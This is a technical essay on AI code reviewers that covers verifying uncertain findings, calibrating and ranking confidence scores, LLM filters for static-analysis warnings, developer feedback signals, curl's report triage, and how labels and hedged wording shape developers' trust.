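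The broad search finds four more real defects than the narrow search, but it also produces five more false alarms and nearly four times as many candidates to check. A team that wants fewer false alarms can make the verification step stricter. Changing the verification step can't recover defects missed by the narrow search, because they were never recorded as candidates.

The double charge shows why the timing matters. An agent that has read only the diff is about 30% confident in the defect. If it is told to report only what it is sure of, it will drop the concern before any agent has opened the `charge` function to see whether it adds an identifier.

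CodeRabbit's experience only partly fits Anthropic's warning. Flores and Vijay (2026), writing for the company, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with CodeRabbit's usual mix of models on 100 open-source pull requests. With Opus 4.8, critical findings fell from 35 to 29 and major findings from 119 to 81, while minor findings and nits roughly doubled. Flores and Vijay tentatively blamed the drop in critical findings on conservative prompts that Opus 4.8 took literally, but a difference of six could easily be chance. A model that strictly obeyed an instruction to report only serious problems should also have reported fewer nits. Opus 4.8 may instead have rated the same problems as less severe.

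Cloudflare's approach seems to contradict Anthropic's, because its search prompts list what not to report. Its engineers consider these lists the most valuable part of the prompts. Some exclusions are safe because an agent can apply them without judging how likely a defect is, such as the exclusion of problems in old code that the change doesn't affect. Others are riskier, such as the rule that the security reviewer must ignore theoretical risks that need unlikely preconditions, because the reviewer has to estimate a probability before anyone has checked the facts.

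Teams should test this advice on the model they use, because a step that helped an older model may only waste computation on a newer one. Anthropic warns in *Prompting best practices* that a technique described for one model may not suit another. For general tasks with Claude Opus 5, it recommends removing added verification steps, because the model checks its own work without being told and the extra steps waste computation. A separate check can still be useful in code review, where it also decides what a developer will see.

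### Suspicions that the repository can't settle

The verification step works well for the deleted rights check because the answer is in the repository. The suspected double charge is different. Suppose the search agent reports it as severe with 30% confidence, and we run the verification step on it.

The reviewer first opens `charge` and finds that the function sends the customer and the amount but no identifier. It then looks for a setting that might turn on duplicate detection and finds none. It has now established what the shop's code does, but the rest of the path runs through the payment service, whose code it can't read.

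The reviewer could still write a test that replaces the payment service with a stand-in that takes the money and then doesn't answer. When the test runs, the shop tries again and the stand-in records two charges. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the stand-in charges twice only because the reviewer wrote it that way. The same test would pass with a stand-in that discarded duplicates. The test proves that the shop sends two requests, which was already fairly clear from the diff, but not that the customer pays twice. To reproduce the real failure, the reviewer would need the payment service itself or a faithful test version of it.

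A filter that requires proof will therefore drop the suspicion, although nothing has refuted it. The reviewer is as confident as before, so by the earlier calculation the comment is still worth posting. If ten such suspicions arose in a year, about three would be real, and the filter would discard all of them.

Existing filters could produce this result. HalluJudge counts a claim as unsupported unless the diff fully supports it, so "this can charge a customer twice" would probably fail. Cloudflare's coordinator drops speculative findings, which might well include this one. Cloudflare acknowledges a closely related limit. Its reviewers can flag a change to how other systems must communicate with a program, but they can't verify that all of those systems have been updated.

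A team can sometimes supply the missing fact in advance. Anthropic's service reads a `REVIEW.md` file in the repository and gives its contents to every agent. A team could write there that the payment service treats two requests without identifiers as separate payments, and the verification step could then confirm the defect. The fact has to be in the file itself, because the service doesn't open other documents that the file mentions. Anthropic warns that a long file weakens the rules that matter most. A team also can't list every outside fact that a future change might depend on.

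The more general remedy is to let the verification step return "undecided" as well as "confirmed" or "refuted". An undecided result would include what the step checked and which fact is missing. For the retry, it would report that `charge` sends no identifier and that the outcome depends on how the payment service treats a repeated request. The reviewer would still have to prove everything that can be checked in the repository, so a comment about code that doesn't exist would still fail. This is compatible with Anthropic's suggested rule about citing lines, since the reviewer can cite a line for each claim about the shop's own code.

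Posting every undecided finding would bring back the excess comments that verification was meant to prevent. The concern that `orders.sort()` may be slow also depends on a missing fact, the number of orders in the largest account, but a slightly slow page does far less harm than a double charge. To decide which findings to post, the reviewer has to weigh how bad each defect would be and how likely it is.

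## Scoring and ranking suspicions

To weigh a suspicion properly, an AI reviewer needs a realistic estimate of how likely the defect is. Models give such estimates easily, but they can be far off. A team can correct them using a record of which findings prove right. Other evidence, such as patterns in the code and developers' past responses, also helps with *triage*, which means deciding which findings to look at and in what order. Makers of static analysers have long used both for this purpose.

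### What "80% confident" should mean

Suppose engineers have checked 250 findings that an AI reviewer had labelled with one of three confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Findings | Correct findings | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 25 points |
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 10 points |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 30% | none |

The reviewer's 30% estimates are well calibrated, but only 55% of the findings it rates at 80% are correct. The simplest correction is to record each 80% rating as 55%. This can change which comments are worth posting. With the times used earlier (10 minutes to check a finding and 20 for a false alarm), a comment about a 25-minute defect has an expected saving of 6 minutes at 80% confidence, but an expected loss of about 5 minutes at 55%.

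The corrected label is still an estimate. With 55 correct findings out of 100, the long-run rate could plausibly be from 45% to 65%, and with only ten findings the range would be much wider. The team also has to check some of the findings it didn't post, or it won't learn whether the low labels are accurate.

*Expected calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and the share correct, with each group weighted by its size. A perfectly calibrated reviewer would score zero. For the table, the error is (100 × 25 + 100 × 10 + 50 × 0) / 250 = 14 percentage points.

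Replacing labels one by one works when there are only three, but a model that can state any percentage may use some of them only once or twice. *Platt scaling* avoids this problem by fitting a smooth curve to all the past outcomes together:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × stated confidence + b))

A program picks the values of *a* and *b* that fit the outcomes best. For the table above, a = 2.1 and b = −1.47 turn 80% into 55% and 50% into 40%, and leave 30% at 30%. The same curve also converts labels that aren't in the table, such as 90%, which becomes 60%.

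### Why a calibrated score can still be useless

If the reviewer had labelled all 250 findings 44%, the share that were correct, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have used the labels to decide which finding to read first.

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied confidence scores for 14 open models that fix bugs, repair vulnerabilities and revise code in response to review comments. The scores were based on the probability a model gives to each token, the small piece of text it writes at each step. Averaging the probabilities of all the tokens hides the uncertain ones, because most tokens in a revision are trivial. After Platt scaling of the average, five of the 14 models had almost the same confidence in every bug fix. The researchers then used the lowest token probability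 instead, so that one uncertain token could lower the whole score, and the models' scores for bug fixes spanned five to nine tenths of the scale.

Fitting separate curves to groups of similar cases also helped, especially for revisions that answered review comments. An AI reviewer's makers could fit one curve to security findings and another to naming problems, if they had enough outcomes for each. But the lowest token probability was worse than the average token probability at ranking the revisions that answered review comments. Lin and colleagues suggest that several edits can satisfy such a comment, so a low probability may only mean that the model had more than one good option. The same could be true of a written finding, where a token's probability may be low because "client" and "customer" both fit, even if the defect itself is not in doubt.

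Better calibration may not help separate right answers from wrong ones, as Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) found in *Beyond Confidence*. They tested seven models on detecting vulnerabilities in C functions and on predicting how a program would fail, if at all. Before correction, the calibration error reached 49 percentage points in the first task and 72 in the second. Platt scaling usually cut it sharply. To test whether the confidence scores were useful, the researchers discarded each model's least confident answers, a few more at a time, and measured the accuracy of the rest. Calibration hardly changed that accuracy. In one case, a correction similar to Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 12.9 points to 2.2, while the overall result of the discarding test stayed at about 0.754.

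These corrections keep any model's findings in the same order. In the example, 80%, 50% and 30% became 55%, 40% and 30%, so a team with time for 100 findings would read the same 100 as before. Calibration does matter to a team that posts everything above a fixed threshold, because it changes which findings pass. The models in this study were small and got only 60% to 64% of the vulnerability cases right, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current reviewers.

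### Where the score comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. OpenAI's guide to building a reviewer with Codex, its coding agent, has the model give every finding a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the guide's GitHub example, the model also rates each finding's priority from 0 to 3, separately from its confidence. The script posts every finding with its confidence score, however low, and doesn't correct the scores against past outcomes. A developer who reads "Confidence: 0.8" therefore can't tell whether such findings are right 80% of the time or 55%.

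A score can also come from agreement across repeated runs. If a model reviews the same change ten times and reports a defect in eight of those runs, the score is 80%. Repetition removes some random mistakes. If a model is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over three runs will be right 78% of the time. If it makes the same mistake in every run, the vote will still be right only 70% of the time. All ten runs could report the double charge based on the same assumption that the payment service accepts duplicates, so their agreement would not be evidence that it does.

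Rathnasuriya and Yang tested a related measure, the agreement among several separately trained copies of a model. They compared it with a single model's confidence, using the largest gap between confidence and accuracy at any confidence level. Using agreement reduced that gap from 24 points to 4 for one model, CodeBERT, but increased it from 13 points to 20 for another, StarCoder.

A separate judge, either a second model or a second request to the same one, can also read a finding and its evidence and score it, though its scores need calibrating too. The judge can catch errors that the first model would repeat, particularly if it can open files and run code as the verification step does.

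Lin and colleagues left out self-assessment and repeated sampling because both require extra model runs, so their results don't show which source is best. A team can find out by scoring the same findings in several ways and checking which score most often ranks correct findings above wrong ones. It can then calibrate that score.

### Ranking warnings by how often the code passes a check

An analyser's warnings don't include a probability, but the surrounding code can help show which are likely to be correct. *Z-Ranking* (Kremenek and Engler, 2003) ranks warnings by counting the places where the code passes a check as well as those where it fails. If code passes a check almost everywhere, a rare failure is probably a mistake in the code, but if it fails half the time, the analyser has probably analysed the code incorrectly.

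The method compares the share of places that pass with an expected share, and divides the difference by the variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (share passed − expected share) / √(expected share × (1 − expected share) / number of places)

Suppose an analyser checks whether a program closes every file it opens, and the expected share is 90%. If one part of the program passes in 99 of 100 places, z = (0.99 − 0.90) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.09 / 0.03 = 3. Other parts could score as follows:

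| Places that pass | Warnings | z |
|---|---|---|
| 198 of 200 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 99 of 100 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 | −4.2 |

A developer would start with the two warnings in the top row and might never reach the five at the bottom. The first two rows have the same pass rate, but the top row scores higher because its rate is based on more places in the code.

An AI reviewer could use similar evidence for the payment change. If 40 calls in the shop's repository retry a request to an outside service, and only the new one lacks an identifier, the omission looks like an oversight (z is about 1.6). If only half of the calls attach one, its absence is much weaker evidence. The method fails when developers have made the same mistake everywhere, because the mistake then looks normal. It also needs many comparable places in the code, and there may be none for an unusual suspicion.

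### Predicting which warnings developers will act on

Other researchers used a project's history to rank warnings. Kim and Ernst, for example, prioritized the kinds of warning that past bug fixes had removed most often. Later studies trained models to predict whether developers would act on a warning, using many facts about the warning, its file and the file's history. One set of these facts became known as the "golden features" because models that used it got almost perfect results.

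Kang, Aw and Lo (2022) found in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* that those results were too good because of two mistakes in how researchers had run the tests. The first was *data leakage*, in which information about the right answer gets into the data that a model uses to make its prediction. Some features measured what share of the warnings in the same context developers had acted on, and counted the warning that the model was supposed to judge. If a file has only one warning, that share is 100% when developers acted on it and 0% when they didn't, so the feature reveals the answer. Nobody knows that share yet when a warning is new.

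The second mistake was that many warnings in the test data were also in the training data, so a model could get them right by memorising them. Kang and colleagues also questioned the labels. The earlier studies had labelled a warning as acted on if it disappeared from a later version of the program. The number of warnings labelled this way depended on which later version they chose, and the labels often differed from people's judgements.

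Developers of AI reviewers could easily repeat these mistakes. If they train a filter on past comments, they should use only facts that were available when the reviewer wrote each comment, and test the filter on comments from a later period. They should also remove near-duplicate comments, since a reviewer may post the same remark on dozens of pull requests.

### Updating the ranking after each verdict

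A fixed ranking doesn't use what a developer learns while working through it. Related warnings tend to be right or wrong together, so the method in *Correlation Exploitation in Error Ranking*, by Kremenek, Ashcraft and colleagues, updates the probability that each remaining warning is right whenever the developer judges one.

Suppose an analyser gives 12 warnings that all assume the function `find_user` can return nothing. Before anyone checks, there is a 50% chance that this assumption is true. If it is true, each warning has an 80% chance of being correct, and if it is false, each has a 10% chance. Each warning therefore starts with a 45% chance of being correct.

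A developer checks the first warning and finds that it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the assumption is true falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 18%

and each of the other 11 warnings falls to 0.18 × 80% + 0.82 × 10%, or about 23%. If the developer had confirmed the first warning, the others would have risen to 72%. After two wrong warnings, the remaining ten would be at 13%, and the developer could reasonably move on to something else.

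The suspected double charge also depends on a shared assumption. If an author replies that the payment service discards duplicates, the reviewer should lower its confidence in every other suspicion that assumes the service accepts them. To do this, it has to record which assumption each suspicion depends on, which is much easier when comments state the missing fact than when they only give a percentage.

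### Language models as filters for analyser warnings

A language model can also read the code behind each warning and judge whether the warning is right. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the Chinese technology company Tencent, using 433 warnings from the company's own analyser. The warnings concerned dividing by zero, reading outside the bounds of a list, or using a reference that points to nothing. Tencent's reviewers had already judged the warnings, and only 105 were real bugs.

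The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to collect the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspected line with a bad value. A model then judges whether these conditions can all be true at once. In the earlier example of the shop's average ratings, one condition would be that the list of ratings is empty when the page calls the function.

| Method | Model | Accuracy | Real bugs kept | False alarms removed | Cost per warning |
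|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Claude Opus 4 | 40% | 83% | 26% | $0.065 |
| LLM4PFA | Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 88% | 94% | $0.12 |
| LLM4PFA | GPT-4o | 93% | 75% | 98% | $0.02 |
| LLM4PFA | Qwen-3-Coder | 94% | 79% | 98% | $0.0056 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here. A filter that rejected every warning would be 76% accurate because most of the warnings were false, and one older model that Du and colleagues tested did this. The last three rows have nearly the same accuracy, but GPT-4o lost about 26 of the 105 real bugs and Claude Opus 4 lost about 13. None of the three kept the 90% of real bugs that Tencent expects.

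The savings are still large. With Claude Opus 4, filtering all 433 warnings cost about $52 and would take about two hours if the model handled them one at a time. Tencent's staff estimated that a person needs ten minutes per warning, or 72 hours for the whole set. A second person then checks every warning that the first one rejects. Du and colleagues recommend replacing one of these two rounds with the filter. They also report that the model's explanations cut the time a person needs per warning from about ten minutes to three. Only five people took part in the interviews about Tencent's process, so the time estimates are rough.

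The filter would probably be less precise in daily use. The researchers had removed warnings with incomplete code from their data. With those included, more than 90% of the analyser's warnings were false. If 900 of 1,000 warnings are false, Claude's version of LLM4PFA would keep 88 real bugs and 54 false alarms, a precision of 62%, compared with 83% in the study. The warnings that every method misjudged also tended to be in long functions with many conditions. The models in the study are now old, though, and newer ones may handle such code better.

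Du and colleagues also left out the warnings that Tencent's reviewers couldn't settle. That made the test fair, since nobody knew the right answers, but it excluded concerns like the double charge. The study therefore shows that a model can cheaply remove warnings that the code refutes, but not what a model does with warnings that the code can neither confirm nor refute.

### What developers' clicks reveal

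Filters and rankings need outcomes to learn from, and the cheapest outcomes are developers' own responses. Google put buttons next to the analyser comments in its review tool. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with a comment, and an author can click "Apply fix" to accept a suggested change. Both can click "Not useful". Sadowski and colleagues calculate a rate for each analyser:

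not-useful rate = "Not useful" / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix")

An analyser whose rate reaches 10% goes on probation, and its developer has to show progress. Google may switch off an analyser immediately if its rate exceeds 25%, but it usually works with the developer to fix the problem. The overall rate was typically around 5% in 2014. After a bug sharply raised the rate for a checker of documentation comments, its developer used the click records and bug reports to find the cause. Without the buttons, developers who saw the bad comments might have started to ignore that checker.

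The rate leaves out everyone who doesn't click. Suppose an analyser posts 100 comments and gets 5 clicks on "Not useful", 35 on "Please fix" and 10 on "Apply fix". Its rate is 5/50, or 10%, which puts it on probation. The share of all comments that were unwelcome could be as low as 5%, if the developers who received the other 50 quietly fixed the problems, or as high as 55%, if they were all annoyed but didn't click. Sadowski and colleagues say that many developers fix a problem in their own editor before the reviewer sees it, and that others ignore findings they don't plan to fix. Google still found the clicks a good sign of annoyance.

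Anthropic adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to every comment from its review service. It counts the clicks after the pull request merges and uses them to tune the reviewer. A thumbs-down can mean the finding was wrong or "noisy". A written reply could explain which, but the service doesn't respond to replies, so a team should probably add any useful explanation to its `REVIEW.md` file.

### Why an ignored comment is an ambiguous label

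Like Google's count of effective false positives, a record of ignored comments doesn't show why developers took no action. They may have postponed the repair, never seen the comment, or checked the concern and found the code safe without replying. A clear rejection is more informative, but Yu and colleagues' relabelling suggested that it is still unreliable.

The problem is worse for uncertain concerns because most suspicions like the double charge will turn out to be harmless and lead to no code change. A system that learns only from code changes would stop posting them, even though they are worth posting by the earlier calculation.

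The system could learn more if developers gave a reason when they dismissed a comment. A few choices would be enough, such as "wrong", "correct but not worth fixing" and "checked, and safe here". The last one would let the reviewer count a suspicion as reasonable even though it led to no change. Always asking for a reason would also take up developers' attention, so a team might ask only about severe findings or a random sample.

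### Turning past review comments into rules

An AI reviewer can learn from human reviewers' past comments instead of from clicks. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, describe a system that does this at the Japanese company GA technologies, where several of them work. A language model turns past comments into rules, which an AI reviewer reads when it checks later changes. To avoid storing rules for things the model would notice anyway, the system is designed to keep a comment only if a model reviewing the same old change can't make the same point by itself in up to three attempts.

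Most of the rules had little visible effect. Over 65 days, 464 rules had at least one chance to be used:

| What happened to the rule | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reviewer named it as the reason for a draft comment | 259 | 56% |
| At least one such comment passed the reviewer's own filter | 195 | 42% |
| At least one of those comments led to a recorded code change | 94 | 20% |

The records don't show why the reviewer never named the other 205 rules. They may not have applied to any change, or the reviewer may have failed to look them up. Asada and colleagues also tried to predict from a rule's length and structure whether it would lead to a comment that passed the filter. Keeping the half of the rules ranked most likely to do so would have kept 54% of the rules that actually led to such a comment, compared with 49% if the rules were chosen at random, and the difference could be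 due to chance.

How often the reviewer names a rule doesn't show how useful the rule is. The researchers read 79 further comments that named one of 12 rules, and in 45 of them the reviewer requested no change. In 27 of those 45, the reviewer said the rule applied but the developer had already met the rule's aim or could deal with it later.

The rules also went beyond what the human reviewers had written. Of the 56 passages from those 12 rules that later comments cited as reasons, only two were explicit in the original discussions, and 16 had no counterpart there. One reviewer had suggested setting a minimum and maximum number of list items. The model turned this into a rule and added a warning about operations whose resource use grows with every item. Two months later, the AI reviewer used that warning to question an error notification inside a loop, and according to the records, the code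 was then changed.

Adding the original discussion or the rule may still be useful. In a small test with ten code changes that needed a comment, a model caught the problem in three without help, in eight with the original discussion, and in all ten with the rule. In five other cases, the model shouldn't have asked for a change because an exception written into the rule applied. It asked anyway in four cases with the original discussion and in two with the rule. The test is too small to settle which works better, but the results suggest that a rule should state its exceptions. A rule that says "never retry a payment" would cause false alarms wherever the payment service discards duplicates.

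### Triage under load at curl

curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet, shows what happens when people have to do the triage themselves. Researchers send the project reports of suspected vulnerabilities, and a small security team has to judge each one. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, describes how the problem changed within months from worthless AI-written reports to a flood of good ones. Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost thirty years ago and still leads its development.

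The curl project began paying rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities in 2019. The share of reports that proved right fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Many of the new reports were what developers call "AI slop", text that a model had produced and nobody had checked, and refuting one could take a long time. The rewards also distorted severity ratings. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, curl paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg said this was why "every report is labeled critical".

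Stenberg tried several remedies. He asked reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards. Yet AI had already helped people find real flaws, and *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes an account that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. A rule against AI-written reports would have blocked those too.

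Since March 2026, the worthless reports have largely stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reported that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to about 15% or 16%, although nearly every report now showed signs of AI. Ending the rewards and better models may both have helped, but it's unclear from curl's experience how much each contributed.

Better reports did not reduce the curl team's work. By May, the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. A false report only has to be refuted, but for a real vulnerability the team also has to write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish a detailed advisory. Stenberg spent almost every day on this and was thinking of reducing his hours for his health. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*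 (2026).

An AI reviewer can find a real bug but overstate its severity. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the curl team's verdicts on 45 suspected vulnerabilities from one AI scan. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. The fix suggested in that last report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Judged as vulnerability reports, the findings had a precision of 11%, but 41 of the 45 (91%) pointed to something worth fixing. A filter that rejected every report with the wrong severity would have lost 36 real bugs.

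curl now sorts reports by severity before they reach the security team. Since October 26, 2026, the project has asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub, where anyone can help with them. Only high and critical ones go through the private process. Researchers who aren't sure how serious a flaw is can still report it privately, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

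## Wording and grading a concern

When an AI reviewer reports a possible defect, the developer needs to know how severe it would be and how likely it is to be real. Review tools usually label concerns, but many labels cover only severity, so a guess can look the same as a confirmed bug. The comment's wording can make up for this if it gives the developer something to check.

### What the labels leave out

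Anthropic's review service puts one of three labels on each finding. According to Anthropic, Important means a bug to fix before merging, Nit means a minor issue that needn't hold up the merge, and Pre-existing means a bug that was in the code before the change. Important and Nit grade severity and Pre-existing gives only the bug's origin, so none of the labels shows how likely the finding is to be correct.

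This leaves no good label for the suspected double charge. "Important" would present it as a bug that the author has to fix, although it probably isn't one, and "Nit" would make a customer paying twice seem minor. Each finding includes a section on why the service flagged the problem and how it verified it, but developers have to click to open that section, so someone skimming sees only the label.

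A team can redefine the Important label in its `REVIEW.md` file, for example to cover only findings that would break behaviour, leak data or block a rollback. Anthropic also suggests a stricter rule for less critical folders, of reporting a finding only if it is "near-certain and severe". That rule makes the reviewer consider confidence before it posts, but the label still shows only severity.

The format in OpenAI's guide to building a reviewer with Codex has separate fields for priority and confidence. The guide's GitHub script prints both in each comment, but its GitLab version has only the confidence field, so on GitLab the payment comment might end with "Confidence: 0.3" and no grade for the harm. OpenAI's sample prompt also doesn't define either number for individual findings, so a model could use 0.3 for the chance that the defect exists or the chance that the author will want to fix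 it.

OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* explains that the company's hosted reviewer flags only P0 and P1 issues, the two highest priorities. A team that also wants to hear about typos in its documentation can instruct the reviewer to treat them as P1, but then developers can no longer assume that a P1 issue is serious.

Many human reviewers begin a minor comment with "nit:", which indicates severity but not confidence. Conventional Comments, a published format for review comments, has reviewers begin with a label such as `nitpick`, `issue` or `question`, and optionally mark the comment as blocking or non-blocking. It recommends `question` for a possible concern that the reviewer isn't sure about. The payment comment could begin with `question (blocking)` to show that the reviewer doesn't know the answer and that the merge should wait for it.

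| Convention | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's labels | Important or Nit | Not shown |
| Codex format, GitHub | Priority from 0 to 3 | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Codex format, GitLab | Not shown | Score from 0 to 1 |
| "nit:" | Minor | Not shown |
| Conventional Comments | `nitpick`, or blocking and non-blocking | Only through `question` |

### Google's case against ratings

Sadowski and colleagues report that Google removed all priority and severity ratings from its analysers' results because it wanted everyone on a team to see the same findings. Google tried to show only important results instead, and when developers flagged a result as unimportant, it improved the analyser. If people disagreed about whether an analyser was useful, Google made it optional, so that it ran only when a developer started it or a project turned it on.

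The change exposed faults that the ratings and filters had hidden. Google's C++ style checker had also been checking Objective-C files, and Objective-C developers had hidden all of its results. Once developers could no longer filter results for themselves, they began to report broken analysers, and Google fixed this one. Google also removed or improved low-priority checks that had little benefit. It received far fewer complaints about why a result had appeared or why two people saw different results.

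A low grade such as "nit" lets a tool's makers post a weak finding without deciding whether it is worth a developer's time. Developers respond by hiding everything with that grade, so the makers get no feedback on what is wrong with the tool. This is a strong argument against posting large numbers of nits. An AI reviewer's makers could follow Google's example and leave most nits out. Anthropic suggests a milder version, in which the service posts at most five nits and gives only a count of the rest.

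The argument for dropping ratings is weaker when a concern is serious but uncertain. Google could drop them because it tried to show only results that were important and nearly always worth acting on, so there was little left to grade. The suspected double charge would be important if real, but it probably isn't. If an AI reviewer posted it in the same form as a confirmed bug, it would look far more certain than it is.

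Google's experience also doesn't separate the effect of ratings from the effect of personal filters. The Objective-C problem stayed hidden because developers could hide results, which they could have done without ratings. A team could therefore show grades on comments without letting individuals filter by them. It's unclear whether that would work as well, because Google didn't run a controlled comparison.

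### Alarms that signal how likely a danger is

Psychologists have tested *likelihood alarms*, which have several levels to show how probable a danger is, whereas an ordinary alarm only sounds or stays silent. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988. They expected it to help people divide their attention, especially if people could act on strong alerts at once and check only the weak ones. Their experiment had just four participants, and the graded alarm helped only when the workload was high.

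In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered supplies, which required some arithmetic, while also deciding whether to repair containers of the finished product. An alarm system checked one container every eight seconds. Half the participants had an ordinary alarm with a red light. The other half had a graded system that raised the same number of alerts but showed red for probable faults and amber for possible ones. Over 100 containers, the graded system gave 16 red alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 amber warnings, which were much less reliable.

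Half of each group could also check an alert by opening a picture of the container and counting marks.

| Response | Ordinary alarm | Graded: red | Graded: amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, when checking was impossible | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Repaired without checking, when checking was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked first, when checking was possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People with the graded alarm trusted their system more and completed more orders correctly. They also made fewer wrong decisions about the containers when they couldn't check the alerts. When they could check, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but people with the graded alarm could skip checking most of the red alerts. An AI reviewer that distinguished confirmed bugs from suspicions might save developers time in the same way.

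Checking was quick in this experiment and always gave a definite answer. Two later studies in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey) found that the graded alarm no longer had an advantage once checking became more demanding. This matters for code review, where checking a suspicion can take an hour. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested graded collision alerts on student pilots and also found no benefit. Wiczorek and Manzey object that those alerts were graded by the distance between aircraft, which is closer to urgency than to probability.

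Adding more alert levels may not help, and leaving out the weakest alerts may be better. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) compared four alarm systems in a similar plant, where 30% of the containers were faulty and nobody could check an alert.

| System | Share of alerts that were correct | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| One level, low threshold | 43% | Repaired after some alerts |
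| One level, high threshold | 69% | Repaired after nearly all alerts |
| Two alert levels | 88% and 29% | Nearly all of the stronger, some of the weaker |
| Three alert levels | 88%, 50% and 18% | Nearly all of the strongest, almost none of the weakest |

The single alarm with a high threshold gave the best results. It missed more faults than the other systems did, but people acted on its alerts so consistently that they overlooked the fewest faults overall. The system with three alert levels did better than the single alarm with a low threshold, but the one with two levels didn't do significantly better. Ten of 14 participants ignored most of the weakest warnings in the three-level system, and half treated the middle level like the strongest. People would probably simplify an AI reviewer's five confidence levels in the same way, so it may be enough to label concerns as either confirmed or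 in need of a check.

These results support Google's practice of showing only strong findings, but only for defects of similar severity. Participants lost two points for every wrong decision, whichever alert it followed, so they never had to weigh an unlikely but serious problem against a likely but minor one. They had also practised on 60 containers in one experiment and 100 in the other, with an immediate signal after each mistake. Zirk and colleagues told their participants exactly how reliable each level was, which developers rarely know about an AI reviewer.

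### How people read "likely" and "possibly"

A reviewer can also express confidence in words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites marketing research in which hedges that suggest a high probability, such as "probably", persuaded people more than weaker ones such as "possibly". People also tend to prefer words to numbers and find them more intuitive, although words are less precise. Even experts often misread numerical probabilities.

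Small changes of wording can make a large difference. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how many people would rely on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | Would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
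| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All of these figures are multiples of four, so each may come from only 25 judgements, and the differences between neighbouring phrases may be due to chance. But people clearly treated "most likely" as close to certain and dismissed almost everything that began with "I'm not sure, maybe". At 30%, the author should check the comment about the double charge rather than believe or dismiss it.

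Hedges can prompt people to check an AI's answers. Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight medical questions, most of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", whether or not they were correct. That group got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% in a group that saw no hedges. People in the first group reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Impersonal phrases such as "There is uncertainty, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

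Randomly placed hedges probably helped because the AI was wrong so often that almost any extra scepticism improved accuracy. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by about 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a better system, random hedges would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. This estimate is rough because the two effects come from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that careless hedging does more harm as reviewers improve.

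People can learn what an AI's confidence score means if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw an AI's answer and its confidence score, guessed whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. Over 50 rounds, people with an overconfident AI went from guessing correctly 55% of the time to 87%, about as often as people with a well-calibrated AI. But when high scores meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to adapt.

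Developers have a harder time because they seldom get such quick feedback. The scores in the experiment were also so informative that a perfect guesser could have been right 97% of the time, whereas an AI reviewer's scores separate correct concerns from mistaken ones far less clearly. Li and Steyvers estimate that, before any feedback, people took 50% confidence to mean the AI was right about 65% of the time, so a new user might also overestimate the chance of a double charge.

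Adding more uncertainty scores doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical answers with one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, a score for each word or no scores. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step led them to check less outside the system, perhaps because the scores looked like a check someone had already done. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy. An AI reviewer that attached a percentage to every claim could likewise make programmers less inclined to open the code.

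### Stating doubt as fact, and hedging everything

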